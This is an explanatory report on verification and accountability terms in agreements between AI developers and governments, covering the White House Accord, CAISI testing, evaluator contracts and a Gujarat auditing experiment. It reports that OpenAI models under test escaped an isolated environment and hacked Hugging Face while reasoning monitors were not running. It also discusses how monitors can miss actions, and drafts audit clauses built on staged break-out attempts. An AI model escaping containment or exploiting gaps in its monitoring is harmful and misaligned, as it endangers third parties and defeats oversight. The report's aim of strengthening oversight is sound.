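# Verification and accountability terms in agreements between AI developers and governments

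## What these agreements are and who signs them

AI developers, the companies that train advanced AI models, make agreements with governments about how they will test those models, who may inspect their work, which uses they will allow and how their boards will oversee safety. The verification and accountability terms in these agreements cover who checks that promises are kept, with what access and how often, who learns the result, and what happens after a breach. Some agreements spell these terms out at length, while others name a checker and leave nearly everything else open.

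A typical promise from a developer is "we test our models before release". A government that believes this still doesn't know which version of the model was tested, whether its safeguards were on, how much time and access the testers had, or what result, if any, would have stopped the release. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, describes giving outside teams early checkpoints, which are saved versions of a model still in development, and results for a checkpoint may not hold for the version customers get. A test with safeguards on shows what an ordinary user could extract, while a test with them off shows what the model can do once someone gets around its refusals. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, report that outside evaluators often get limited access, limited information and little time. They add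 that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means.

Because the promise concerns "release", a developer could keep it and still cause harm during testing. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models under test had escaped an isolated environment and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. Not For Private Gain (2026), an advocacy group that tracks OpenAI's duties as a charity, quotes the company's admission that the monitors meant to read its models' written reasoning "did not run on the evaluations in this incident". California's attorney general has since sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was foreseeable because the company chose to test dangerous models in "a flawed and exploitable testing environment", as the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

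### Evaluation, audit, attestation and the rest

Verification means gathering evidence on whether a party has done what it agreed to do. The verifier is whoever gathers that evidence, and can be a government body, a nonprofit, a commercial auditor or the other party to the agreement.

People often confuse verification, which checks whether a party kept its word, with evaluation, which measures a model. In 2025, for example, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department body that tests AI models, evaluated OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent. It found two new security flaws and built an attack that worked about half the time, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). These findings bear on whether OpenAI kept its word only if it had promised something about such flaws, such as fixing them within a month.

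An audit is a structured examination of a claim or practice, carried out against a stated standard by someone other than those responsible, that ends in a reported conclusion. The nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) did something close to an audit in 2026. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had argued in a risk report that there was very little catastrophic risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, automating research and development. METR read the argument alongside non-public material from Anthropic. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR was judging the argument for safety, so the model may still have been safe. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public version in response. METR calls the work an external review, which is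 a more accurate term than "audit" because AI has no settled standard like those accountants use.

A reviewer can also judge whether evidence supports a claim without confirming that the evidence is sound. In 2025, METR reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report whose evidence included capability tests, a pilot alignment audit and the observed behavior of deployed models. Confirming that such tests ran as described requires access to logs, systems and people.

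In an attestation, a party formally states that a fact is true and can be held responsible if it is false, unlike in a reassuring blog post. The other side gathers no evidence itself. For example, the safety organization Apollo Research is assessing models inside OpenAI under a contract quoted by the commentator Zvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo may not publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so.

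An accountability term states who must answer for a failure, to whom, and with what consequence. The consequence, if there is one, is the remedy, which can be a deadline to fix the problem, suspension, termination or a penalty. Accountability differs from transparency in that a company that publishes a damning report about itself is transparent, but it is accountable only if somebody can demand a correction or impose a consequence.

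Legitimacy is a party's accepted right to set terms, inspect, restrict or refuse. It overlaps with legal power but is not the same. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits under state law, and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) identifies OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity". That gives her a recognized basis for asking about safety. A company can write limits on an army's use of its model into a contract, but there is far less agreement on whether it should have a say in that use.

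### Five kinds of agreement

The most familiar kind of agreement is the purchase contract, in which the government pays the developer for work and either side may ask for limits on use. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic $200 million to develop AI for national security, and OpenAI, Google and xAI won awards of the same size that year, according to CBS News' *What's behind the Anthropic-Pentagon feud*. Anthropic's relations with the Pentagon broke down in early 2026 over such limits.

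Testing agreements let a government body evaluate a developer's models without buying anything. In May 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent body, announced new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says that CAISI evaluates models before their public release and may continue to assess them afterwards. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, and developers frequently supplied versions with safeguards reduced or removed. MeriTalk dates the first such agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, to August 2024; CAISI has since renegotiated them. Both companies call their work with CAISI and its British counterpart voluntary, which could mean only that they chose to sign. NIST's announcement does not specify whether a developer that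 has signed may still withhold a model. It does refer to "voluntary product improvements", which suggests that developers have no duty to act on bad results.

A political accord is a public pledge without legal force. President Trump and executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding". The signatories committed to internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to receive the reports and see that problems are fixed. The National Law Review points out that the accord imposes no penalties, puts no agency in charge of compliance and does not require audit results to be published. Its accountability term is therefore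 incomplete, because the committee must answer for repairs but the text sets no consequence if it fails.

The accord had two well-known predecessors. In July 2023, seven developers made voluntary commitments at the Biden White House, including internal and external security testing before release. In May 2024, around the time of a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks that set thresholds for intolerable risk. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Neither set of commitments gave governments a right to inspect or included penalties.

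Companies give undertakings to a law officer when they need that officer not to oppose a plan. In 2025 OpenAI wanted to recapitalize its for-profit arm as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who have supervisory duties over nonprofits, agreed not to object in exchange for promises that OpenAI's nonprofit would keep the power to appoint and remove the new company's directors, and that those directors would consider only the mission, not stockholders' profits, on safety and security. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sends disputes to the San Francisco Superior Court and ends only if both sides consent in writing. Its factual basis is weaker than its legal one, because the attorney general says he relies solely on information and representations that OpenAI has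 attested are true, rather than on verified findings.

Developers sign contracts with outside evaluators to carry out promises made elsewhere. Six METR employees now have office space, company hardware and internal access at Anthropic, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They are embedded evaluators, meaning staff of a verifier who work inside a developer for a period. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but has a redaction right, which lets it remove narrowly defined kinds of information from what they publish. In return, METR's team has accepted binding obligations, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. In November 2026 OpenAI signed with four evaluators, Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, and said the work supported its commitments under the White House Accord, according to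 ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Zvi accepts that this plausibly satisfies the accord but objects that it falls short of OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's earlier pledge to give embedded evaluators the same access as an employee.

The government is not a party to these evaluator contracts. If METR found that a developer's controls fell short of what the accord describes, the accord would not entitle the White House to be told. Officials would learn what METR was free to publish and whatever the developer chose to share.

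| Kind and example | Who promises what to whom | Does it bind in law? | Who checks | Is the text public? | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase contract: the Pentagon's 2025 awards | Developers promise AI work to the military, which pays and may accept limits on use | Yes | The Pentagon checks the work; no outside check on use is publicly known | No | Contract remedies such as termination; officials also threatened Anthropic with a wider ban |
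| Testing agreement: CAISI and three developers, May 2026 | Developers promise CAISI access to models before and after release | Voluntary to enter; the force of the clauses is unclear | CAISI, with evaluators from other agencies | No | NIST has announced no consequence |
| Political accord: the White House Accord | Six companies pledge four layers of controls and audits, alongside the president | No | Each company's own team, an outside evaluator and a board committee | Yes | Embarrassment, and perhaps later legislation |
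| Undertakings to a law officer: OpenAI, October 2025 | OpenAI promises two attorneys general that its nonprofit keeps control and that safety decisions follow the mission | Yes, for California's signed memorandum | The attorneys general, largely through notices, meetings and OpenAI's own information | Mostly; a key supporting contract is not | In California, a court case; the memorandum sets no fixed penalty |
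| Evaluator contract: METR at Anthropic | Anthropic promises access and freedom to publish; METR promises confidentiality | Yes | METR checks Anthropic | No, only the parties' descriptions | No published remedy; METR may publicly dispute redactions |

### Where the text is secret

The White House Accord and California's memorandum are public. Trump posted the accord on Truth Social, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The accord is not binding, and several of the documents that are binding are not public.

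NIST announced CAISI's testing agreements without publishing them. The Pentagon's contracts are not fully public, and unnamed sources told the press what limits Anthropic wanted. The federal framework for reviewing advanced models, which supports an executive order of 2 June 2026, is also secret. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the president to release the framework and have it developed transparently.

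Even OpenAI's undertakings are not fully public. The memorandum requires a separate contract giving the nonprofit's safety committee an effective right of approval over the company's safety and security actions. OpenAI must send that contract to the attorney general but has not published it. Not For Private Gain argues that without the contract, outsiders don't know how OpenAI interprets "safety and security", so they cannot tell what the committee may approve or block in practice.

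There is a fair case for keeping test methods and findings secret. A list of the weapons-related tests that CAISI runs could help a developer train a model to pass them, and a description of a flaw could help an attacker. These reasons hardly apply to terms such as how many days a developer has to hand over a model or which side may end the agreement. Without seeing these terms, an outsider cannot recognize a breach of them even when the facts are public.

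### Checking in both directions

Most of these terms let governments check developers. CAISI tests models, and California's attorney general can demand information about certain corporate changes and hire experts to study them. He also keeps powers that don't come from the memorandum. In November 2026, he sued OpenAI under general state law on public nuisance and business practices, asking a judge to order changes at the company and make it give up profits, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified.

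Developers also try to restrict how governments use their models. Anthropic asked the Pentagon to rule out using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for final targeting decisions without any human involvement. A senior Pentagon official told CBS News that the dispute had nothing to do with either use and that the department had issued only lawful orders. Another official said that legality is the Pentagon's responsibility as the end user. Emil Michael, the undersecretary for research, worried that the military might come to depend on a model and then be blocked by a company's restriction in an emergency. That is a reasonable concern about what the limits should be, but it leaves open how either side would know whether the military was keeping to them.

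When one side doubts the other, the developer is in a much weaker position than the government. A government can sue the company, stop buying from it or pass a law. The Pentagon considered invoking the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic, and later sought to label the company a supply chain risk, as Engadget recounts in *Google, Microsoft and xAI agree to provide US government with early AI*. A company can refuse to sell or renew, or go to court over the contract, but it first needs to know what happened. Claude was running on classified networks through Palantir, a defense contractor, and Anthropic said it had not discussed Claude's use in specific operations with the Pentagon. If a company limits use in that setting but has no right to see logs or question users, it has to rely on the military's word.

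## Writing a commitment that can be checked

A verifier compares what a party did with what it promised, so even a verifier with full access cannot check a vague promise. If a developer promises "robust" controls, an inspector who reads every log can still only offer an opinion on whether they were robust. The drafter prevents this by settling six things, preferably in order.

A commitment that can be checked first has to identify who is making it. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) shows that when the White House set dates for carrying out its Accord in December 2026, it listed SpaceX in place of xAI, the company named in the Accord. Elon Musk runs both, and the change may never matter. A contract would remove the doubt by naming the legal entity, the companies it controls and any successor.

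The commitment also needs to define which models and activities it covers. "Frontier model" has no fixed meaning, so the text needs a rule for sorting models, such as an amount of computing power, a score on a named test or a list. Activities are easier to overlook. For example, the Accord's monitoring clause covers "training and deployment", and a lawyer could argue that the testing that led to the Hugging Face hack was neither.

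The required act should be something an observer could watch someone do, like publishing a document or running a test. Verbs like "support" and "empower" can mean almost anything. "Ensure" promises an outcome, so a developer that promises to ensure its models never hack anyone breaks its word at the first incident, however careful it was. If it promises to run a monitor instead, it can keep its word even if an incident occurs. A drafter who wants to require both care and results needs a separate clause for each.

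The text needs a date or a deadline tied to an event, such as "14 days before release". It also needs to specify what record must exist afterwards, who keeps it and for how long, which people often leave out. A missing record proves nothing unless the agreement required one, in which case its absence is itself a breach that a verifier can establish in an afternoon.

Last is the test for "done", meaning the facts that count as keeping the promise, and who decides if the parties disagree about them.

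### Obligation, precision and delegation

*The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) uses three components to describe how firm an international commitment is. Obligation is the degree to which a rule legally binds the parties. Precision is how unambiguously the rule defines what they must, may or must not do. Delegation is the authority the parties give to a third party. A body that only helps them bargain has little authority, one that gathers information and monitors has more, and one that can rule on disputes has a great deal.

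They wrote mainly about states, but the scales also apply to companies if "legally binding" includes contracts and statutes. A commitment can rate high on one scale and low on another. California's memorandum with OpenAI binds the company and leaves the final decision to a court, yet outsiders still don't know what "safety and security" covers in it. A pledge with no legal force can still be precise. Precision mostly determines whether anyone can check a commitment, and the other two scales determine whether checking has consequences.

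### The White House Accord

The Accord is one page long, and its full title is "White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". "Super intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI. The signatories were President Trump, Anthropic's Dario Amodei, Google's Sundar Pichai, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, Nvidia's Jensen Huang, OpenAI's Greg Brockman and xAI's Elon Musk, according to Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026).

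After a general statement that companies are responsible for developing their technology safely, the text sets out four "layers of controls and audits". The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes nearly all of it. Each company agrees to have:

1. Internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether they pursue the goals their developers meant them to) during training and deployment, in "areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats". The controls must also ensure that models do not hack or access technical systems "in unintended ways".
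2. An internal team that makes sure the controls, monitoring and detection are operating as intended, and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection are operating as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that oversees the people running the controls and the internal and external reviewers, receives their reports, and ensures that someone fixes the problems they find.

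The companies also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. According to a closing passage, "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", and the companies commit to the steps whether or not that happens.

The Accord sets no penalties, names no supervising agency, and does not specify who qualifies as an auditor, what makes an auditor independent, which methods auditors should use or what they must report, as the National Law Review points out. It also leaves open what the board committee must do when an auditor finds a serious problem. The phrase "as intended", which sets the standard for both the second and third layers, is a less obvious weakness because the company decides what it intends. If the company designs a monitor to read only one in a hundred of a model's actions, the monitor is operating as intended even though it misses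 the other ninety-nine.

The signed text had no dates. On 3 December the administration's AI task force, which Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton chairs, met the six companies, and the White House published a timetable that evening. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets it out:

| Deadline | Steps each company agreed to take |
|---|---|
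| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own safety monitoring team; engage an outside auditor; publish a dated plan for its technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls; "aim to" have an independent board committee meet and review compliance |

The pledges are still voluntary, but they are much easier to check than the September text. On 1 January a journalist can ask each company who its auditor is, and a company that cannot name one has missed the deadline.

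The auditor's job may also have changed. Under the Accord, the auditor assesses whether the company's controls work. Under the December statement, companies hire an auditor "to monitor model safety", which an auditor could do by testing a model without looking at the controls. *EUA* (2026), from the Brazilian outlet TNOnline, reports that the companies also stressed the need for standards for auditing internal controls and agreed to coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. So it seems they will hire auditors before anyone has settled what an audit of such controls should measure.

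### The Paris Call

President Macron of France hosted the signing of the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November, six weeks after the Accord. Its signatories promise to build a common framework for evaluating models and managing their risks, to accept responsibility according to their role, and to share warnings about serious incidents.

Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) is in places more demanding than the Accord. Its signatories commit to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities establish or recognize, under those authorities' oversight. They also agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format. Governments take on duties too, such as offering confidential channels for whistleblowers. Developers promise mechanisms to shut down models within their control, including during training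 and internal use. A verifier could check the shutdown promise by asking for a demonstration.

The clause on outside testing is far weaker. Developers will support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A developer that has never let an outsider test a model could argue that refusing is consistent with its existing practice. The document has no deadlines or shared risk limits, and the French safety group CeSIA complained that it lacks teeth (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*).

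Official copies of the Paris call differ in wording. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Dutch version call for urgent results in "transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification". The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) has the same sentence without "verification". The difference has little practical effect in a declaration this loose, but it could decide a case over a contract, which is why contracts identify one authoritative text.

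The table below gives a rough placing of these documents on the three scales, with California's memorandum for comparison.

| Document | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord, September text | Low | Low: no dates or definitions | Low: an outside evaluator assesses but cannot rule |
| White House Accord with December dates | Low | Medium: five dated steps, one of them only an aim | Low |
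| Paris Call | Low | Low: no dates, and testing only "where appropriate" | Low: a role for national authorities, with no powers specified |
| California's memorandum with OpenAI | High | Medium: clear on who appoints directors, unclear on "safety and security" | High: a court decides disputes |

### Redrafting one sentence

The Accord's opening statement calls for companies to have "robust internal processes and controls to ensure that their technology behaves as intended", and to find and fix problems promptly. Two people with the same evidence could easily disagree about whether a company had done this. The redraft below covers one part of the promise, keeping models out of systems they shouldn't access, and makes it specific enough that they would agree. The numbers are illustrative.

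The first step settles who, which models and what act:

> Each signatory, including every company it controls, will monitor every model it trains using more than 10^26 computing operations. Monitoring means running software that reads the model's actions and raises an alert when the model tries to reach a system not on the list approved for its task. Monitoring is required during training, testing and internal use.

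This commitment takes computing power and engineering time, since somebody at the developer has to write and maintain a list of approved systems for each task. The developer can no longer switch the monitor off when it slows down an experiment, or answer criticism by pointing to some other control and calling that one robust. The public still bears some risk, because the clause doesn't cover a dangerous model trained just under the threshold. Customer use would need a separate clause, because monitoring it means reading customers' work.

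The strangers could now agree on what the company should be doing, but they would have no way of finding out whether it had. The second step adds a date and a record:

> From 1 March 2027, the signatory will log when monitoring starts and stops during each run, along with every alert, and will keep each log for two years. An employee will review each alert within 24 hours and write down what happened and what the signatory did.

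Meeting such a commitment requires the company to have staff on call at weekends, but the bigger concern is probably legal risk. A log full of alerts that nobody followed up is excellent evidence for a plaintiff or an attorney general, so a company's lawyers will resist creating one. The same log would help a careful company show that it had behaved well.

Suppose monitoring then fails on three runs out of 40,000. One stranger calls that a breach, since the text covers every model, while the other thinks it's a very good record. There is also a hole in the evidence. A monitor that never started leaves no entry in its own log, so the log looks perfect. OpenAI's monitors failed in just this way in July. The third step deals with both problems:

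> The company meets this commitment for a quarter if an outside reviewer confirms three facts. First, monitoring was on throughout at least 198 of 200 runs that the reviewer drew at random from the company's record of computing jobs. Second, an employee reviewed every alert in those runs within 24 hours. Third, the monitor caught at least 18 of 20 break-out attempts that the reviewer staged. The reviewer will report the figures to the board committee and the government within 30 days after the quarter ends.

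The developer now has to open its job records to an outsider and risk a clear, reportable failure. It also has to perform better than the clause seems to ask. If monitoring works on a share *c* of all runs, the chance of passing the first test is the chance of drawing no more than two unmonitored runs in 200:

P(pass) = Σ (k = 0 to 2) C(200, k) · (1 − c)^k · c^(200 − k)

With *c* at 99%, the chance of passing is about 68%, so a company that monitors 99 runs in 100 would fail about one quarter in three by chance. At 99.9% it would almost never fail, and at 95% it would pass about once in 400 quarters. A developer should calculate these odds before signing, and might reasonably ask for a larger sample or a second draw after a narrow failure.

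To check most of the third draft, the reviewer compares a list of jobs with a list of monitored runs and counts the gaps, which takes access and patience but little understanding of the model. Only the staged break-outs need specialist skill. Trump's remark to reporters that it is "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*) is true of judging whether a model is safe, but most of these checks don't require that judgment.

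The redraft covers only one control against one danger, so it is narrower than the Accord's sentence, which covers biological and chemical threats and anything else a model might do wrong. A full agreement would need several such clauses, and it would make sense to keep the broad sentence above them as a statement of purpose.

### Where drafting goes wrong

The most common failure is an undefined threshold, such as "frontier", "promptly" or "appropriate". If the agreement doesn't say who interprets the word, the party that made the commitment usually does, and so decides what the commitment requires. Drafters who can't agree on a definition can at least name who decides. For example, "where the national testing body considers it appropriate" is still vague, but it takes the decision away from the developer.

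The phrase "aim to" makes a commitment hard to check. The companies "will aim to" have a board committee meet by 31 January. If the committee hasn't met by then, the company can say that it tried and cite an email proposing a date as evidence. Companies have legitimate reasons to avoid an absolute promise, since directors fall ill and calendars clash. A better clause would require the meeting by 31 January and, failing that, a published explanation and a new date within a week.

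The commitment requires a company to hire an auditor by the December date, but it doesn't require the auditor to finish an audit. Signing an engagement letter is enough. The company would still have kept its promise if the auditor started in the summer, spent months waiting for access, or lost the contract before writing anything. OpenAI signed with four evaluators in November, so it may have met the requirement already. A more useful clause would set a date for the report, list the records the auditor can see, and require the company to give notice if the engagement ends early.

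Duties can also come in the wrong order. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, criticized OpenAI's proposal for a federal framework for this, saying it "reads as a list of obligations but is really a sequence with unstated prerequisites". The December timetable has the same problem. The board committee is supposed to review compliance by 31 January, which is also the deadline for the minimum standards and a month after the deadline for hiring the auditor. If the committee meets on time, it may have no audit findings to read and no finished standards to compare them with.

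Finally, a company can satisfy a measure without serving its purpose. It can rename an existing team as its internal safety team, or write "minimum internal standards" that describe what it already does. The redraft above has the same weakness. If employees must review every alert within 24 hours, tired employees can click "reviewed" just before the deadline without examining the alert. A reviewer could counter that by re-examining a sample of closed alerts, though this would mean more work for both sides. Making the commitment more precise does not solve this problem and can make it worse, because people can then see the minimum they need to do to comply.

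### The case for loose wording

Negotiators in other fields often choose vague terms, and there are serious arguments for doing so. In *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance*, Abbott and Snidal (2000) accept that precise, binding rules applied by a third party have advantages, but emphasize that actors often prefer to relax one or more of those features.

The pace of change in AI, the usual argument against detailed rules, justifies loose wording for only some parts of a commitment. The National Law Review suggests that a duty to have effective controls and independent testing may age considerably better than a rule specifying how to build a model, which seems right. In the redraft, the computing threshold and the kinds of break-out attempt that the reviewer stages would go out of date, but the date, the log, the reporting line and the name of the company would not. A drafter can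 move the numbers that would go out of date into a schedule that the parties revise twice a year, with the old numbers standing until they agree on new ones. The Accord itself had no dates in September and five in December, and adding them required no technical advance.

The evidence is poor for a second argument, that loose wording attracts more signatories. The Accord required very little, but only six companies signed. Microsoft's Satya Nadella, AMD's Lisa Su and Palantir's Alex Karp attended the White House meeting and did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Microsoft then signed the Paris Call, while Google and Meta, which had both signed the Accord, did not. The two texts are about equally loose, so something else must explain who signed which, perhaps which government was asking. The Seoul commitments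 of 2024 drew sixteen companies despite their firmer promise about risk thresholds, but those companies could set their own thresholds, which made the promise less demanding than it sounds.

The December timetable is a more direct test because it tightened an existing pledge, and all six companies accepted it. They may have accepted it partly because it is still voluntary and its hardest item is only an "aim". Nobody can know who would have signed a stricter Accord in September, so vagueness may still have helped attract signatories. But the response to the timetable suggests that a government can ask for dates without losing every signatory.

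Competition law gives a better reason for caution. The law firm Crowell & Moring warns in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) that the companies' regular meetings to set standards may raise antitrust concerns, and notes that plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to "pace" AI development. An agreement among six rivals on when to hold back a model looks much more like collusion than an agreement to keep logs. If a number would limit what companies build or sell, it is probably safer for a government to set it, or for each company to agree on its own number with the government separately.

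Zuckerberg defended the Accord as "a start". Starting with loose terms is reasonable if the text also sets a date for making them precise, but "over time" does not set one. A clause could give the parties until 31 March to define "frontier model" and apply a stated computing threshold from 1 April if they fail. A party that prefers vague terms would then have a reason to negotiate, because it could no longer keep them vague by delaying.

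## Choosing and paying the verifier

The December timetable gives each company that signed the White House Accord until 31 December to engage an outside auditor. The company picks the auditor, negotiates the fee and decides whether to rehire it. Illinois law SB 315 will work in much the same way. From January 2028, it will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent compliance audits and publish summaries, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

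In most audits, whatever the industry, the audited party chooses and pays the auditor. An auditor who wants next year's contract then has a reason to please the client. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, knew of no market where auditors are hired differently. They ran a randomized experiment in India to find out what happens when someone else chooses and pays the auditor.

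### The Gujarat experiment

The state of Gujarat has required yearly environmental audits of its more polluting plants since 1996. Each plant hired its own auditor, whose team visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured air and water pollution, and reported to the plant and the state regulator. As safeguards, the regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off auditors who filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years running. But plants could still shop for a lenient auditor, and they appear to have done so, since they paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost about 40,000. Many auditors evidently weren't taking all the readings they reported.

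The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities, in 2009 and 2010. A lottery put 233 plants under new terms and left 240 under the old ones. The new terms had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
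- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also visited a sample of plants under the old terms. Auditors had reported that 93% of these plants met the legal limit for suspended particulates, a form of air pollution, but the colleges found that 59% exceeded it. Auditors often reported figures just under the limit, presumably because these were less likely to attract attention. Across all pollutants, 29% of audit readings falsely showed a plant within the limit.

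The new terms cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of terms, and the same firm reported more violations at the plants where the pool paid it, so the result can't be due to better auditors joining the new scheme. Auditors under the new terms still reported suspiciously many particulate readings just below the limit, so some false reporting continued.

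About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants under the new terms. Nearly all of the improvement was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants, so the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. Duflo and colleagues link this pattern to the regulator's penalties. Readings more than ten times the limit led to a closure warning or a utility cut over 70% of the time, compared with less than 10% for readings slightly over the limit. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction because it depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. Capping the top 1% of readings roughly halves the effect.

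The researchers changed the terms as a package, so they couldn't measure what each part contributed. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that the pay helped, but nobody randomized the timing. The researchers argue that the parts depend on each other. A plant that still chooses its auditor can keep looking for a lenient one even if a pool pays the fee, and a plant can bribe an auditor assigned by an outsider if nobody repeats the readings.

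### What carries over to AI

An AI evaluator that hopes for another contract has much the same incentive as a Gujarat auditor. The point about fees also applies, because a fee too small to cover the work encourages invented or superficial results.

The plants that reduced their pollution were the ones with the most to lose from an honest report. The Accord has no penalties, so more honest audits of AI developers might change little, although bad publicity could partly make up for that.

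Random assignment would be harder here than in Gujarat, which had 42 audit firms and hundreds of plants in the first year of the experiment. Six companies signed the Accord, and only a handful of organizations have experience evaluating their models. An evaluator also needs far longer to understand a developer's systems than an auditor needs to sample a factory's wastewater, so assigning a new evaluator every year would waste much of what the last one learned. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in markets like this.

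Repeat checks would work only partly for AI. The colleges measured the same pollutant at the same place with the same technology, and compared it with a legal limit. AI has few such limits, and two honest evaluators can disagree about whether a model is dangerous. A second reviewer could still rerun a sample of tests or count the training runs that a monitor missed. But tying an evaluator's pay to agreement with a second reviewer on matters of judgment would be a mistake, because evaluators would start guessing the other reviewer's conclusion.

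The experiment also didn't test whether industry will pay into a pool. The researchers raised the money themselves, so no plant had to contribute.

### Who selects and who pays now

Developers choose most of the outsiders who examine them. Government testers are an exception, because CAISI picks its own staff and the developer decides only whether to sign an agreement. A board committee's independence depends on who appoints the directors. At OpenAI, the nonprofit appoints them.

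METR takes no funding from AI companies or their executives, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. It did not accept payment for investigating how OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, and it assessed Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 under an unpaid agreement, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports. METR can afford this because of its donors. In August 2026, it announced about $71 million in commitments over the previous six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024, according to CNBC (2026).

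Refusing fees doesn't make an evaluator fully independent. METR has disclosed that its work with unreleased models and its free use of companies' products "incentivize a cordial relationship with AI companies", as quoted in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). An evaluator that loses access to unreleased models loses much of its work, so access can influence it as a fee would. Donors can have interests too. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, and other critics question METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

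In September 2026, Anthropic took a different approach with the consulting company Accenture. Anthropic will pay directly for a team of evaluators embedded at the company and led by Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such evaluation, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). In the same announcement, Anthropic said the money should come from "pooled or government sources" in the long term, but no pool existed at the time.

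### Other business with the developer

Accenture's commercial ties to Anthropic are probably a bigger conflict of interest than the evaluation fee. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Accenture is the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025, and NPR found that neither company's press release addressed the potential conflict. If evaluators at Faculty, which Accenture owns, found that Claude was unsafe for business customers, they would be damaging a product that Accenture promotes.

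On the day of Anthropic's announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed an open letter asking for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". The Straits Times quotes the letter's minimum conditions:

- AI developers should not own or govern the evaluator.
- The evaluator "should not have other significant commercial business with them".
- The evaluator should not accept any payment or reward that depends on its findings.

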